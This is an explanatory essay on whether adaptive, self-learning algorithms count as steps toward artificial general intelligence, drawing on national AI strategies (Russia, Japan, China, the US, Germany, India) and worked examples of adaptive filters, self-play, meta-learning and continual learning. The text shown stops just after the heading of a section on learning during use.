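# Are adaptive, self-learning algorithms a step toward artificial general intelligence? How to assess the claim

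## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do, or learn to do, the broad range of cognitive tasks that people can. An adaptive algorithm is a program that changes its own behaviour in response to the data it processes while running. Some governments and researchers claim that algorithms that adapt and learn by themselves are a step toward AGI.

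Versions of the claim appear in both government policy and research. The President of the Russian Federation's decree *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), which has a national strategy attached, lists "automatic machine learning" among techniques whose purposes include AGI. Voss (2002) makes the claim more explicitly in *Essentials of general intelligence*, defining general intelligence as the ability, in principle, to learn anything, and arguing that the direct way to build it is to design a highly adaptive system that acquires its own knowledge and skills.

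The sentence contains three statements, and a reader can check each of them separately:

- Adaptation: the system really does change its behaviour by learning.
- Target: general intelligence, in some stated sense, is what the work aims at.
- Link: the adaptation brings general intelligence nearer.

Any of these statements can be true without the others. A spam filter that updates itself whenever a user marks a message as junk adapts, but it isn't built to reach general intelligence. A laboratory may seriously aim at AGI with a system that stops learning when it is released. A system built with AGI in mind may adapt continually but get its breadth of ability from something else, such as the amount of data in its original training. It is easy to take evidence for one statement as evidence for all three. For example, a film of a robot adjusting its grip to an unfamiliar cup supports only the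 statement about adaptation.

### What changes when a system learns

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer can carry out step by step. In machine learning, the word can refer to either the model, which does the task, or the training algorithm, which adjusts the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction, classification or generation. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is set by a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights using examples.

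A model with a single weight is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose it estimates the price of a house, in thousands of euros, by multiplying the floor area by a weight *w*. With *w* = 2, its estimate for a house of 100 square metres is 200. The house then sells for 300. The training algorithm compares the two figures and moves the weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. One common rule is:

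new *w* = old *w* + *η* × (actual price − estimate) × floor area

Here *η* is the learning rate, a small number that controls the size of each correction. If *η* is 0.00001, the correction is 0.00001 × 100 × 100, or 0.1, so *w* becomes 2.1 and the estimate for the same house rises to 210. After many sales in a steady market, *w* settles near the typical price per square metre. Nobody typed that price into the program, but people chose the formula, the examples and the rule for correcting errors. The term "self-learning" can hide how much of the work they did.

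Large models follow the same principle with many more weights. As Bengio and colleagues describe the process, developers first collect and clean the data, then pre-train the model on it for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses with further examples and feedback. They then combine the model with other components into a usable system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Deployment means making that system available to its users. Each time someone uses it, the model applies what it learned in training to a new input, which engineers call inference. Ordinary inference does not change the weights.

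Suppose the house-price model has settled at *w* = 3 when its owner deploys it, and prices then rise by half. If the owner has switched off the correction rule, the model stays frozen at *w* = 3 and its estimates come out a third too low. If the rule keeps running after every sale, the weight drifts up toward 4.5 and the estimates become accurate again. Both models learned from data, but only the one with the rule still running is adaptive in the sense defined above.

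Many real systems fall somewhere in between. The owner might retrain the model every spring on the year's sales. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar practice for large models, continual fine-tuning, in which developers update a model with new knowledge and skills by training each version on top of the last. To a customer, the system may look as if it has learned from experience, although people decided when it would learn and from what. Voss objected to this kind of arrangement, writing that systems that do all their learning in batches are in many cases unable to adapt beyond their initial training set without reprogramming or retraining.

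A system can also behave differently without any change to its weights. For example, developers may give it access to a database of recent facts, or a language model may do a task better because its input contains a few worked examples, an effect known as in-context learning. Whether such changes count as "adaptive" is debatable, but a report that a system "learned" something does not necessarily mean that its weights changed.

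### Narrow, general and "strong"

The house-price model is adaptive but narrow, because it would only estimate house prices even if its correction rule ran for ever. Bengio and colleagues define narrow AI as a model or system designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking web search results or playing chess. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2018 by the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, notes that Deep Blue could not even play tic-tac-toe.

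"General" is harder to define than "narrow" because some definitions require much more than others. Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI as models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks. They include some models that predict protein structure, since researchers can adapt these to related tasks such as predicting where small molecules will bind. Such models have some breadth, but far less than the human range of abilities. The same glossary defines AGI as equalling or surpassing human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. NITI Aayog's definition of general AI, which refers to "a wide range of tasks in a wide range of environments", falls somewhere between the two. A system could meet that definition and still fall well short of AGI as the glossary defines it.

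"Strong AI" is the most confusing of these terms because writers use it in two unrelated senses. One concerns ability. The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) calls AI "strong" when it matches or exceeds human intellectual capabilities, and "weak" when it solves specific problems. In this sense, strong AI roughly means AGI, and weak AI roughly means narrow AI.

The other meaning concerns minds and comes from the philosopher John Searle. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) defines strong AI as the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, and so understands rather than merely behaving as if it did. Weak AI is the more modest view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, which Searle did not object to. NITI Aayog follows this second tradition with some changes. It defines weak AI as "simulated" thinking and strong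 AI as thinking with a conscious, subjective mind, and it lists narrow/general as a separate pair. Keeping the two pairs separate is the right practice. According to a summary by Proulx (2007), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel preferred "artificial general intelligence" to "strong AI" to avoid confusion with Searle's term.

An example shows the problem with confusing these meanings. Suppose a system does every task in an insurance office, including answering letters, checking claims, reconciling the accounts and training new staff, as well as the people who used to do them. It has come a long way toward general intelligence in the sense that concerns ability, but doing more office tasks would not show whether it is conscious.

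In his best-known argument, Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes alone. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding. Critics reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper does understand. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room, and he would then be the whole system but still understand no Chinese.

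Whether or not Searle is right, more good answers will not settle this dispute, because both sides already agree about the quality of the answers. Adding a capacity to learn does not change the position much. Searle directs his argument at any purely formal program, and rules for revising one's own rules are also formal rules, which the man in the room could follow without understanding the symbols.

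Someone might argue that the office system learns by itself, that learning by itself leads to strong AI, and that strong AI has a mind, so the office system is on its way to having a mind. The conclusion depends entirely on "strong AI" changing its meaning from breadth of ability to having a mind. Sceptics make the reverse mistake when they say that a system cannot be a step toward AGI because it is not conscious. If AGI means a range of abilities, consciousness is irrelevant. The decree of the President of the Russian Federation makes this confusion easy, since it equates AGI with strong AI and describes it as able to solve various problems and also "to think". The rest of the argument here concerns ability.

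### How the claim can fail

The claim may be false, or one of its words may be too vague for the claim to be either true or false.

"Self-learning" is probably the main source of confusion. It can mean learning without hand-written rules, learning without examples that people have labelled, or learning that continues after deployment. In its loosest sense it is just machine learning, which Bengio and colleagues define as learning from data without explicit programming. The house-price model meets that definition even when its parameters are fixed. The Russian decree includes "self-learning" in its definition of AI as a whole, so the term cannot distinguish the systems that lead to general intelligence. The German Federal Government goes further and describes even "weak" AI, the problem-specific kind, as capable of self-optimisation. If "self-learning" means only machine learning, the claim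 is only that machine learning is a step toward AGI. That may well be right, but it gives a ministry or a funder no reason to favour one learning system over another.

If "general" is left undefined, nobody can check whether a system is general. A definition can partly settle in advance whether adaptation is a step toward AGI. Voss treats generality and adaptability as nearly the same thing, varying along a continuum from hard-wired responses, through the flexibility of a dog, to human learning. In this view, a generally intelligent system is one that can acquire skills, however few it starts with. Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly treats adaptiveness as one defining feature of intelligence, though not the only one, and emphasizes what a system can learn to do over what it can already do. Anyone who accepts these definitions has already granted that more adaptation, if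 it is broad enough, is progress. Under a definition based on performance, such as the AGI entry in Bengio and colleagues' glossary, a system that no longer learns would qualify if it did every cognitive task as well as people do, so adaptation counts as progress only if it improves results.

Voss's continuum also limits how far his own definition supports the claim. The house-price model belongs at the rigid end, where a system adapts a little, within one narrow domain. Moving toward generality can also weaken performance on a single task. Voss observes that, other things being equal, Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also made it able to learn language and direct air traffic. Better adaptation to one task can therefore move a system away from generality.

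The remaining term, "step", means partial progress, so assessing the claim requires a way to measure it. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, reviewed ways of measuring general intelligence and found that human-level AGI may be relatively straightforward to recognise when it arrives. He mentions the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, and a robot that can graduate from school or university. But he called measures of partial progress "controversial and problematic". If Wang is right, fixed tests do not solve this problem, because once researchers have settled on a set of test problems, someone can design a system that does well on those and can do nothing else. Wang would measure how far and how fast a system's abilities change over time, which is much harder than scoring a fixed test.

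A careful reader does best to check these points in an order, since a bad answer early on can make the later questions pointless.

1. Read the exact words of the claim, and note whether its author uses "strong AI" for ability or for a mind.
2. Find out what in the system changes, when it changes, and who supplies the data. If nothing changes after training, the claim is about ordinary machine learning.
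3. Fix a definition of general intelligence, and see whether it already includes the ability to learn.
4. Ask what "a step" would be under that definition, and what result would show that no step had occurred.
5. Look for a test on tasks outside those the system trained on, and for a comparison with a frozen control, the same system with its learning switched off.
6. Only then weigh the results.

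## What national AI strategies say about learning systems and general intelligence

A government may use a national strategy to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), set it as a goal, fund research on adaptive learning as a way of reaching it, or report that researchers have come closer to it. Only a report of progress would amount to a finding that adaptive algorithms are a step toward AGI, because a government can do the other three for years before anyone gets nearer to it.

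### Russia's strategy of 2019

Russia's strategy names AGI as a research aim and lists adaptive learning in the same paragraph. President Vladimir Putin approved it on 10 October 2019 by Decree No. 490, and it covers the years to 2030. The connection between learning and AGI is based on paragraphs 5, 9 and 30.

Paragraph 5, which contains the definitions, lists the "automatic machine learning" mentioned earlier among techniques that may help in developing AGI. The others are the autonomous solution of various problems, the automatic design of physical objects, and algorithms that work with partly labelled data or very little data. Engineers usually use "automatic machine learning" for software that chooses and tunes a model with little human help. The resulting model can remain unchanged after deployment, so the item does not show that the drafters were thinking of systems that keep learning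 in use.

Paragraph 9 of the decree of the President of the Russian Federation distinguishes weak AI from strong AI and classes systems built with machine learning as weak, because they can solve only highly specialised problems. It describes AGI as able, like people, to solve various problems, think, interact, and adapt "to changing conditions". The English translation uses "AGI" where the Russian original, the President of Russia's *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019), has a phrase that literally means "universal (strong) artificial intelligence". The difference matters little, since the paragraph requires the ability to solve only "various" problems, not all of them.

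Adaptation is therefore one of the four abilities in the Russian government's 2019 description of AGI, so research that makes algorithms more adaptive addresses only part of what the government meant by the term.

Paragraph 9 also describes the creation of AGI as a complex scientific and technical problem that will need the natural sciences, engineering, the social sciences and the humanities. Paragraph 6 describes machine learning as a method by which systems "independently formulate rules" from data. These paragraphs are hard to cite in support of the claim that self-learning leads to AGI, because the government already regarded existing systems as learning by themselves and still classed them as weak AI.

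The strongest wording comes in paragraph 30, on basic research. Such research must aim at fundamentally new results, "including the creation of artificial general intelligence", and at the strategy's other objectives. Three priorities follow:

- simulating biological decision-making systems, such as a bee swarm or an ant hill;
- "autonomous self-learning and the development of algorithm adaptability to new objectives";
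- breaking difficult tasks into parts without human help, and finding and combining solutions.

Adapting to new objectives is harder than adapting to changing conditions. A model that keeps up with rising house prices is adapting to changing conditions. If it could use what it had learned about houses to value boats or plan a delivery route, it would be adapting to a new objective and widening the range of tasks it can do. That ability is closer to general intelligence than most of what people call self-learning.

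But in the English translation, paragraph 30 names AGI first and then includes the three priorities among the strategy's "other objectives". It presents AGI and adaptability as aims of the same research, without stating that one leads to the other. It is reasonable to infer that the drafters saw a connection, since paragraph 9 makes adaptation part of AGI, but the same reading would also make the simulation of ant hills a step toward AGI.

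Under paragraph 31 of Russia's 2019 AI strategy, government support for basic research must secure Russian leadership in "prospective artificial intelligence techniques", a category that includes work directed at AGI. In the same strategy, the government defined AGI, set it as a research goal, and made adaptive learning a priority. It did not report that anyone had made progress toward AGI.

### What Russia changed in 2024

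Paragraph 59 of the strategy provides for amendments every three years. Decree No. 124, which Putin signed on 15 February 2024, made around 40 pages of changes, according to the state news agency TASS. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, count ten new definitions and say the section on the progress of AI was completely rewritten and now covers large language models and generative AI. All three work for Sberbank, a Russian bank that is also a major AI developer. DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024), a notice from a regulatory news service, lists "strong artificial intelligence" among the newly defined terms.

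Russia's official definition of AI also changed. In 2019 it covered technology that imitates human cognitive functions, "including self-learning and seeking solutions without a predetermined algorithm". Betelin (2024), in *Научные проблемы обеспечения технологического суверенитета в области технологий искусственного интеллекта*, gives the amended definition, which keeps the search for solutions without a predetermined algorithm but drops self-learning. The 2019 text required results "at least comparable" with those of human intellectual work, and the amended one requires results that are comparable or better.

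The goal also seems to have become less ambitious. Osadchuk (2025), in *Об основных направлениях развития технологий искусственного интеллекта как инструмента научных исследований*, reports that the revised strategy covers strong AI and creating the conditions for it. He works at Digital Economy, whose AI working group helped update the strategy. The 2019 text directed basic research at creating AGI itself. Creating the conditions is a much easier commitment to meet, since a new computing centre or scholarship programme might count.

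The same wording appears in later plans for research funding. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko announced a competition to select new flagship research centres in 2025. According to HSE, a university in Moscow, these centres will work on adapting large foundation models for the economy, "creating conditions for strong AI", and making AI easier to use every day. Large models now come first, a priority Putin had signalled in November 2023, when he told a conference that the new edition of the strategy would concern "first of all" broader research on generative AI and large language models, as Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly* reported.

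Large models also make the line that paragraph 9 draws between weak and strong AI harder to maintain. Osadchuk calls them powerful tools for specific tasks and calls strong AI an ideal that nobody can yet attain, but in a footnote he says large foundation models serve a great number of different tasks. These models rely on machine learning, which the 2019 strategy confined to "highly specialized problems", yet they already go beyond such problems and can hold a conversation. If solving various problems and interacting no longer separate weak AI from strong AI, the distinction has to depend on thinking and adapting, and people disagree about what would count as thinking in a machine. The ability to adapt may well become more important to the Russian distinction than its drafters intended.

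A research centre's official name is a poor guide to its progress toward strong AI. One of the twelve Russian centres that Osadchuk counts, at ITMO University, is called "Strong Artificial Intelligence in Industry". His examples of its work include counting windows and advertisements on buildings from images, calculating the properties of a rock formation about ten times faster, and working out the geometry of molecular structures. He chose these examples to illustrate AI as a research tool, so the centre may also do broader work, but they are all specific tasks and are not evidence of progress toward strong AI in the sense of paragraph 9.

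Putin came closest to reporting progress in a speech on 11 December 2024 at AI Journey, an annual conference in Moscow (President of Russia, *AI Journey international conference*, 2024). According to TASS, he said that generative AI had recently become much better at thinking and that more and more experts expected the ability to reason to lead to strong AI. The speech did not amend the strategy, and it credited reasoning, not self-learning, with bringing strong AI closer. Putin also did not name the experts. The definition of strong AI had changed too, to technologies that will outperform people "in key activities", which says less about breadth than paragraph 9 does.

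### Japan's learning robots

The headline aim of the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3* is to build, by 2050, AI robots that learn by themselves, adapt to their surroundings, "evolve in intelligence" and work alongside people. The goal is part of Japan's Moonshot programme, which funds ambitious long-term research. Its detailed targets are robots that people feel comfortable with, robots that work where people cannot easily go, and automated systems for scientific discovery. General intelligence is not among them. "Evolve in intelligence" comes closest, but it specifies no level of intelligence to reach, and a robot could become more intelligent every year and still be able to do only a narrow range of tasks.

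Japan's Moonshot Goal 3 added generality in a late 2025 revision. Yasuo Kuniyoshi, a University of Tokyo professor due to become the goal's programme director on 1 December 2025, set out what he wanted from applicants in the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Moonshot Goal3 PD’s policy*. Following a revised draft of the research plan, work over the next five years will concentrate on general-purpose humanoid robots. The aim for 2050 is "True General-purpose Autonomy", which Kuniyoshi describes as robots that can flexibly do anything people can do and empathise with human values and emotions.

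This is more demanding than AGI in one respect, because AGI concerns cognitive tasks, while a humanoid must also do physical ones, such as climbing scaffolding or fastening a button. The empathy requirement also goes beyond most definitions of AGI. A system that did all office work as well as people do could count as AGI and still be useless to this programme.

Kuniyoshi writes that today's humanoids achieve specific tasks through extensive learning and parameter adjustment, and need both again whenever the task changes. He expects applicants to do better. One of his examples is helping a person to dress. The robot has to fetch the clothes, spread them out, undo the buttons, help the person into them and do the buttons up again. Rehearsing each movement many times would not be enough, because the robot must still succeed if the clothes are not in the expected place or a sleeve is inside out.

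"Learning" therefore means different things in the original goal and the new policy. A robot that improves through long training on one task has learned in the ordinary machine learning sense, and people might call it self-learning. Kuniyoshi treats the need for such training as the present limitation. He wants robots to adapt quickly to tasks they have not practiced, the ability that would make adaptive learning matter for generality.

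The budget limits reflect this. Integrated projects, which must combine the robot's intelligence and its body, can receive up to 3 billion yen in direct costs over five years. The limit is 1 billion yen for specialised projects on one part of the problem, and 100 million yen for riskier early research on subjects such as cognitive development. Of the governments discussed here, Japan's comes closest to explicitly funding adaptation as a route to general ability, although it does not use the term AGI or claim to have achieved it. Kuniyoshi argues for the funding on the grounds that current robots lack the ability and that significant innovations are still necessary.

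### China and the United States

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on 20 July 2017. Part I includes a claim about the present state of adaptive learning, which is rare in national AI strategies. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), it describes China as "initially possessing the capability for leapfrog development in adaptive autonomous learning" and several other fields. This means that China is ready to advance in those fields, which does not mean that it has already done so. The State Council later admits that China lacks major original results in basic theory and core algorithms.

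Part II of the plan sets objectives for 2020, 2025 and 2030. They include breakthroughs by 2025 in AI "with autonomous learning ability" but do not mention general intelligence. Part III lists self-adaptive and autonomous learning among the subjects of basic research that might fundamentally change AI. The aim of this research is AI that is easier to interpret and has "strong generalization capabilities".

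Generalisation is easy to confuse with general intelligence. In machine learning, it means performing well on examples that were not in the training data. The house-price model generalises if it gives good estimates for houses outside that data, but it still only estimates house prices. The two ideas are related because stronger generalisation can extend to less familiar cases and eventually to different tasks. However, a plan to improve generalisation is not necessarily a plan to build general intelligence.

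The plan's research topics may mention general AI once, in Box 1, which lists "data-driven common AI data models and theories". The usual Chinese word for "general" in AGI, *tongyong*, can also mean "common", so the phrase may be a translation of "general AI". Even if it is, the plan lists that topic under big data, and lists unsupervised learning, learning from small samples and similar methods separately under machine learning. The State Council funds adaptive learning and reports modest readiness in it, but does not present it as the way to AGI.

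The United States government wrote more directly about how learning relates to generality. The National Science & Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), which sets priorities for federal research, describes general-purpose AI as a long-term goal. Such systems would match the "flexibility and versatility" of human intelligence across many kinds of mental work, including language, perception, reasoning and planning. Broad learning abilities would let them transfer knowledge between domains and learn interactively from experience and from people.

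Paragraph 30 of the Russian strategy mentions adaptability and AGI together. In the American plan, broad learning allows a general system to transfer knowledge, which is a reason to think better learning would bring general AI nearer. The council also wanted more emphasis on machine learning that can "interactively and persistently learn", which fairly describes a system that keeps learning after deployment. But it listed this need alongside others, such as commonsense reasoning, planning and knowledge representation, so learning is probably only part of what the plan considers necessary for general AI.

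The council said that current systems were "still far" from general AI and that most researchers believed it to be decades away. Its example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaGo learned partly by playing against itself, which made it a very good example of self-learning for its time. The council nevertheless classed it as narrow, because using it on a wider range of problems would take significant re-engineering. It also noted that a person would need hundreds of years to play as many games as AlphaGo had needed in training, while a master-level human player would have played only a few thousand.

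Those judgements date from 2019, and researchers' expectations have changed a great deal since then. The first seven of the plan's eight strategies continue from the 2016 edition, and the passage on general-purpose AI is outside the part marked as a 2019 update, so it probably carries over earlier text. The council's commitment to fund this work was also loose, because the plan gives an expectation for the overall federal portfolio and does not set research agendas for particular agencies.

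The four texts sort as follows. The row for Russia gives the wording of 2019.

| Text | Defines general AI | Sets it as a goal | Supports adaptive learning as a route to it | Reports progress toward it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2019 | Yes, in paragraph 9 | Yes, for basic research | Partly: paragraph 30 lists both without connecting them | No |
| Japan, Moonshot Goal 3 with the 2025 policy | Yes, for robots | Yes, by 2050 | Yes | No |
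| China, 2017 | No | Perhaps as one research topic | No: it supports adaptive learning for other stated purposes | No, only readiness in adaptive learning |
| United States, 2019 | Yes | Yes, in the long term | Yes, as one need among several | No, "still far" |

Readers may also see adaptive, self-learning algorithms described as "small steps" toward AGI. None of the passages quoted above contains that phrase. They usually present adaptive learning as a research priority, sometimes because the government hopes that general intelligence will follow. Anyone who attributes "small steps" to a national strategy should be able to cite the paragraph where it appears.

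### Governments that set general AI aside

India and Germany published their strategies in 2018, and both gave general AI a much smaller role. NITI Aayog defined it for Indian policymakers and called it a long way off. The German Federal Government went further and based its strategy on "weak" AI.

Germany's choice contrasts most clearly with Russia's because the two governments classify adaptation differently. Paragraph 9 of the Russian strategy lists adapting to changing conditions among the abilities of strong AI, whereas the German government described weak AI as already capable of self-optimisation. Both would call the house-price model weak, even with its correction rule running. Under the Russian description, though, its adjustments at least resemble something strong AI would do. The German description treats them as normal behaviour for a weak system, so making them faster or more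 accurate would not suggest that the system was becoming anything else.

The German position defines what the strategy should cover. Like a Russian research priority, it does not settle whether adaptive learning could lead to general intelligence.

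## Working out what a system learns, when, and from what

The German government's phrase about self-optimisation fits an echo canceller in a telephone network as well as it fits a program that learns chess by playing against itself. The two systems learn different things, at different times and from different evidence. Four questions bring out the differences between "adaptive" or "self-learning" systems:

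1. What changes? It may be a few numbers, all the weights of a network, the input, an external memory or the structure of the system.
2. When does it change? It may change before deployment, or afterwards, while people are using the system.
3. What signal drives the change? It may be labels that people supplied, a reward, or the system's own predictions.
4. What do people still set? They may choose the goal, the data, the learning rate and the structure.

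The first three questions are close to the ones *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses to sort learning methods: when learning happens, where the result is stored, and how the update works. The fourth matters here because the word "self-learning" suggests that the answer is "nothing", which is never true.

### A filter with one weight

An adaptive filter is a program that follows a changing quantity by correcting itself after every measurement. The simplest one uses the house-price rule with a learning rate of 0.5. For an input *x*, a weight *w* and a measured value *y*, that gives

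new *w* = *w* + 0.5(*y* − *wx*)*x*

Suppose the input is always 1, the weight starts at 0, the target is 2, and each update moves the weight by half the error. The first error is 2, so the weight moves to 1, then to 1.5 and 1.75. If the target now becomes 3, the weight moves to 2.375 and then to 2.6875.

Each correction removes half of the remaining error. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) describes the general rule, least mean squares, which dates from 1960. In the paper's version, every step removes a fixed fraction of the error, and the practical range given for that fraction is 0.1 to 1. Each correction is also divided by the squared size of the input. The simple rule above omits this division, so at *x* = 2 it overcorrects, and the error changes sign without getting smaller.

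One weight changes after deployment, and the learning signal is the measured value. People chose the input, the target, the learning rate and the straight-line form. Engineers built such filters into high-speed modems and into echo cancellers for long-distance telephone circuits. An echo canceller that keeps adjusting throughout a call is adaptive in a way that a language model with frozen weights is not.

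Choosing the learning rate involves a compromise. A rate of 1 would have taken the weight straight to each target, but it would also have copied every measurement error. Jin, Zheng and Guo (2026), in *Momentum LMS Theory beyond Stationarity*, analyse a version of the filter that also carries forward part of its previous correction. When the noise and the movement of the target are both random and average out to zero, they show that the lasting error is at most of the order of

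*a*/√*μ* + *b*√*μ*

where *μ* is the learning rate, *a* reflects how much the target moves and *b* reflects the noise. Raising *μ* shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is smallest at *μ* = *a*/*b*, so whoever sets the rate is in effect guessing how restless the target is compared with the noise.

A learning rule can also keep running while hardly adapting. The 2019 paper *Meta-descent for Online, Continual Prediction* contrasts tracking, in which a system keeps updating its weights on recent data, with convergence on a fixed answer. Some popular algorithms shrink their learning rate over time to help convergence. This suits a problem that stays the same, but after a long run they respond only weakly to change.

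Even a well-tuned filter can't learn a curve. Suppose *y* = *x*² and the input alternates between 1 and −1. The right answer is always 1, but the weight would have to be 1 for one input and −1 for the other. Starting from 0, the weight moves to 0.5, −0.25 and 0.375, and eventually swings between about 1/3 and −1/3. Every prediction is then about −1/3. Learning makes the predictions worse here, because a filter frozen at 0 would always predict 0, which is closer to 1.

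This limit can be hard to see when the input changes slowly. Since *x*² is *x* times *x*, the filter can treat the curve as a straight line whose slope is *x*. If the input rises gradually from 1 to 1.5, the weight can keep up with the slope. Jin and colleagues show that filters of this type can handle a broad class of nonlinear systems by treating them as linear systems that change over time. But the filter stores only the slope it needs at the moment, so if the input jumps back to 1, the first prediction will be wrong.

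Adding to the structure can remove such limits. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (Mohr and Frochte, 2026) describes a predictor built from many small neural networks, each trained on the errors that the earlier ones left. When a new labelled dataset arrives, the program compares its error on the old and new data. If the gap passes a threshold, it retrains the existing networks, and if that is not enough, it adds more. Mohr and Frochte call this continuous learning, although the predictor changes only when a new dataset arrives. The new data must have the same inputs and target as the old, so a model that predicts bicycle hires can keep adding networks but will still predict only bicycle hires.

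### Learning by self-play

In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In self-play, the system's opponent is a copy of itself. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, the program behind *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It learns in a cycle:

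1. The network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win.
2. A search uses these figures to look ahead along the most promising lines, which usually gives a better choice of move than the network alone.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the result.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the move probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and the estimate comes closer to the actual result.
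5. The updated network plays the next games.

"Self-learning" is a fair description because nobody supplies examples of good play, but people still supply the rules, the reward, the network structure and the search settings. The rules matter most, because they let the program play as many games as it needs and score each one without error. Few tasks outside games come with rules that allow anything similar.

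AlphaZero does all its learning before deployment, and its weights normally stay fixed when it plays a real opponent, so it is self-learning but not adaptive in the sense used here. Its generality is in the training procedure, which worked for Go, chess and shogi. Each set of weights covers only one game, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

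### Meta-learning

Meta-learning is meant to help a system learn new tasks faster. It uses an inner loop, which learns one task, and an outer loop, which adjusts how the inner loop learns, for example by changing its starting weights or learning rate.

The one-weight filter can illustrate this. Suppose it will meet two tasks, with targets of 2 and 4, and can make only one correction on each. If it starts from 0, it reaches 1 and 2, leaving errors of 1 and 2. The outer loop compares these errors over many rounds and moves the starting weight to 3. From there, one correction gives 2.5 and 3.5, leaving an error of 0.5 on each task. The filter now learns either task faster, although the correction rule has not changed.

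The improvement depends on the new task resembling the old ones. With a target of −20, one correction from the learned start of 3 gives −8.5, while one correction from 0 gives −10, so what the outer loop learned now slows the filter down. People usually choose the family of tasks on which a meta-learner trains, and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) points out that a meta-learner has no guarantee of success outside that family.

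A similar two-level arrangement can adjust learning rates while a system runs. In a test from *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024), a program must track 20 target weights. Fifteen stay at 0. The other five are each +1 or −1, and one of them switches sign every 20 samples. The best approach is a low learning rate for the fifteen and a high one for the five. IDBD, a 1992 method that learns a separate rate for each weight, performed as well as a version that was told which weights never change. Conventional methods did worse. But *Learning to Accelerate by the Methods of Step-size Planning* (2022) notes that a person must still set how fast IDBD changes the rates.

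### Learning new tasks without losing old ones

When the filter's target moved from 2 to 3, the filter lost the old value, which did no harm because nobody needed it any more. But a network that learns to read X-rays and then invoices has to keep both abilities. Continual learning is learning from a sequence of tasks or data without losing earlier abilities. Its main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier ability when it trains on something new.

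Forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many purposes. Training on task B changes whichever weights reduce the error on B, including some that were important for task A, and the training signal for B does not penalise the damage. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, point out that forgetting does not occur when data from all the tasks are mixed together, because training then adjusts the weights to suit every task at once.

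Replay imitates that mixing by storing some examples from old tasks and training on them alongside the new ones. All the weights may still change, but any change that damages an old task now produces an error that training can correct. Replay requires extra storage and computing time. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered it impractical for large numbers of tasks because the stored data would grow with the number of tasks. But a small sample may help a lot, and Hou and colleagues cite work on language models in which a small store of old text kept the loss of earlier ability close to negligible.

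Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead proposed elastic weight consolidation, which keeps no old examples and protects the weights that matter most to the old task. While the network learns task B, training minimises

loss on B + Σᵢ (*λ*/2) × *F*ᵢ × (*w*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)²

The loss is a number that measures error. For each weight *w*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A, and *F*ᵢ estimates how sharply the error on A would rise if that weight moved. *λ* sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. The penalty works like springs that pull each weight back toward its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to task A.

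Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1 after task A. Task A depends only on the first weight, so *F* is 10 for the first and 0 for the second. Task B requires the two weights to add up to 6, and its loss is half the squared difference between their sum and 6.

- Ordinary training moves both weights equally, to 3 and 3. The network has learned B and ruined A.
- With equally stiff springs on both weights (*F* = 10 for each, and *λ* = 1), both stop at about 1.33. They add up to only 2.67, so A suffers little but the network has barely learned B.
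- Elastic weight consolidation leaves the first weight at 1 and moves the second to 5. The network can now do both tasks.

The formula comes from probability theory. By Bayes' rule, all the information about the weights in task A's data is contained in one probability distribution, which gives the plausibility of each weight setting after task A. Calculating it exactly is infeasible, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve centred on the old weights. The curve is narrow for weights with a high *F*, and its logarithm gives the squared penalty. The approach also relies on large networks having many weight settings that perform equally well, which makes it likely that a good solution for B lies close to the one for A.

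Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), who repeated part of the work under the same title, found that the method led to much less forgetting than ordinary training but slightly less efficient learning of new tasks. People make some of the important decisions. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose *λ* by trying different values, and the method depends on identifying when one task ends and another begins. For a set of video games, they added a separate component to work out which game the system was playing.

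### Learning during use

Language models can adapt during use in three ways, which differ in where they store what they learn.

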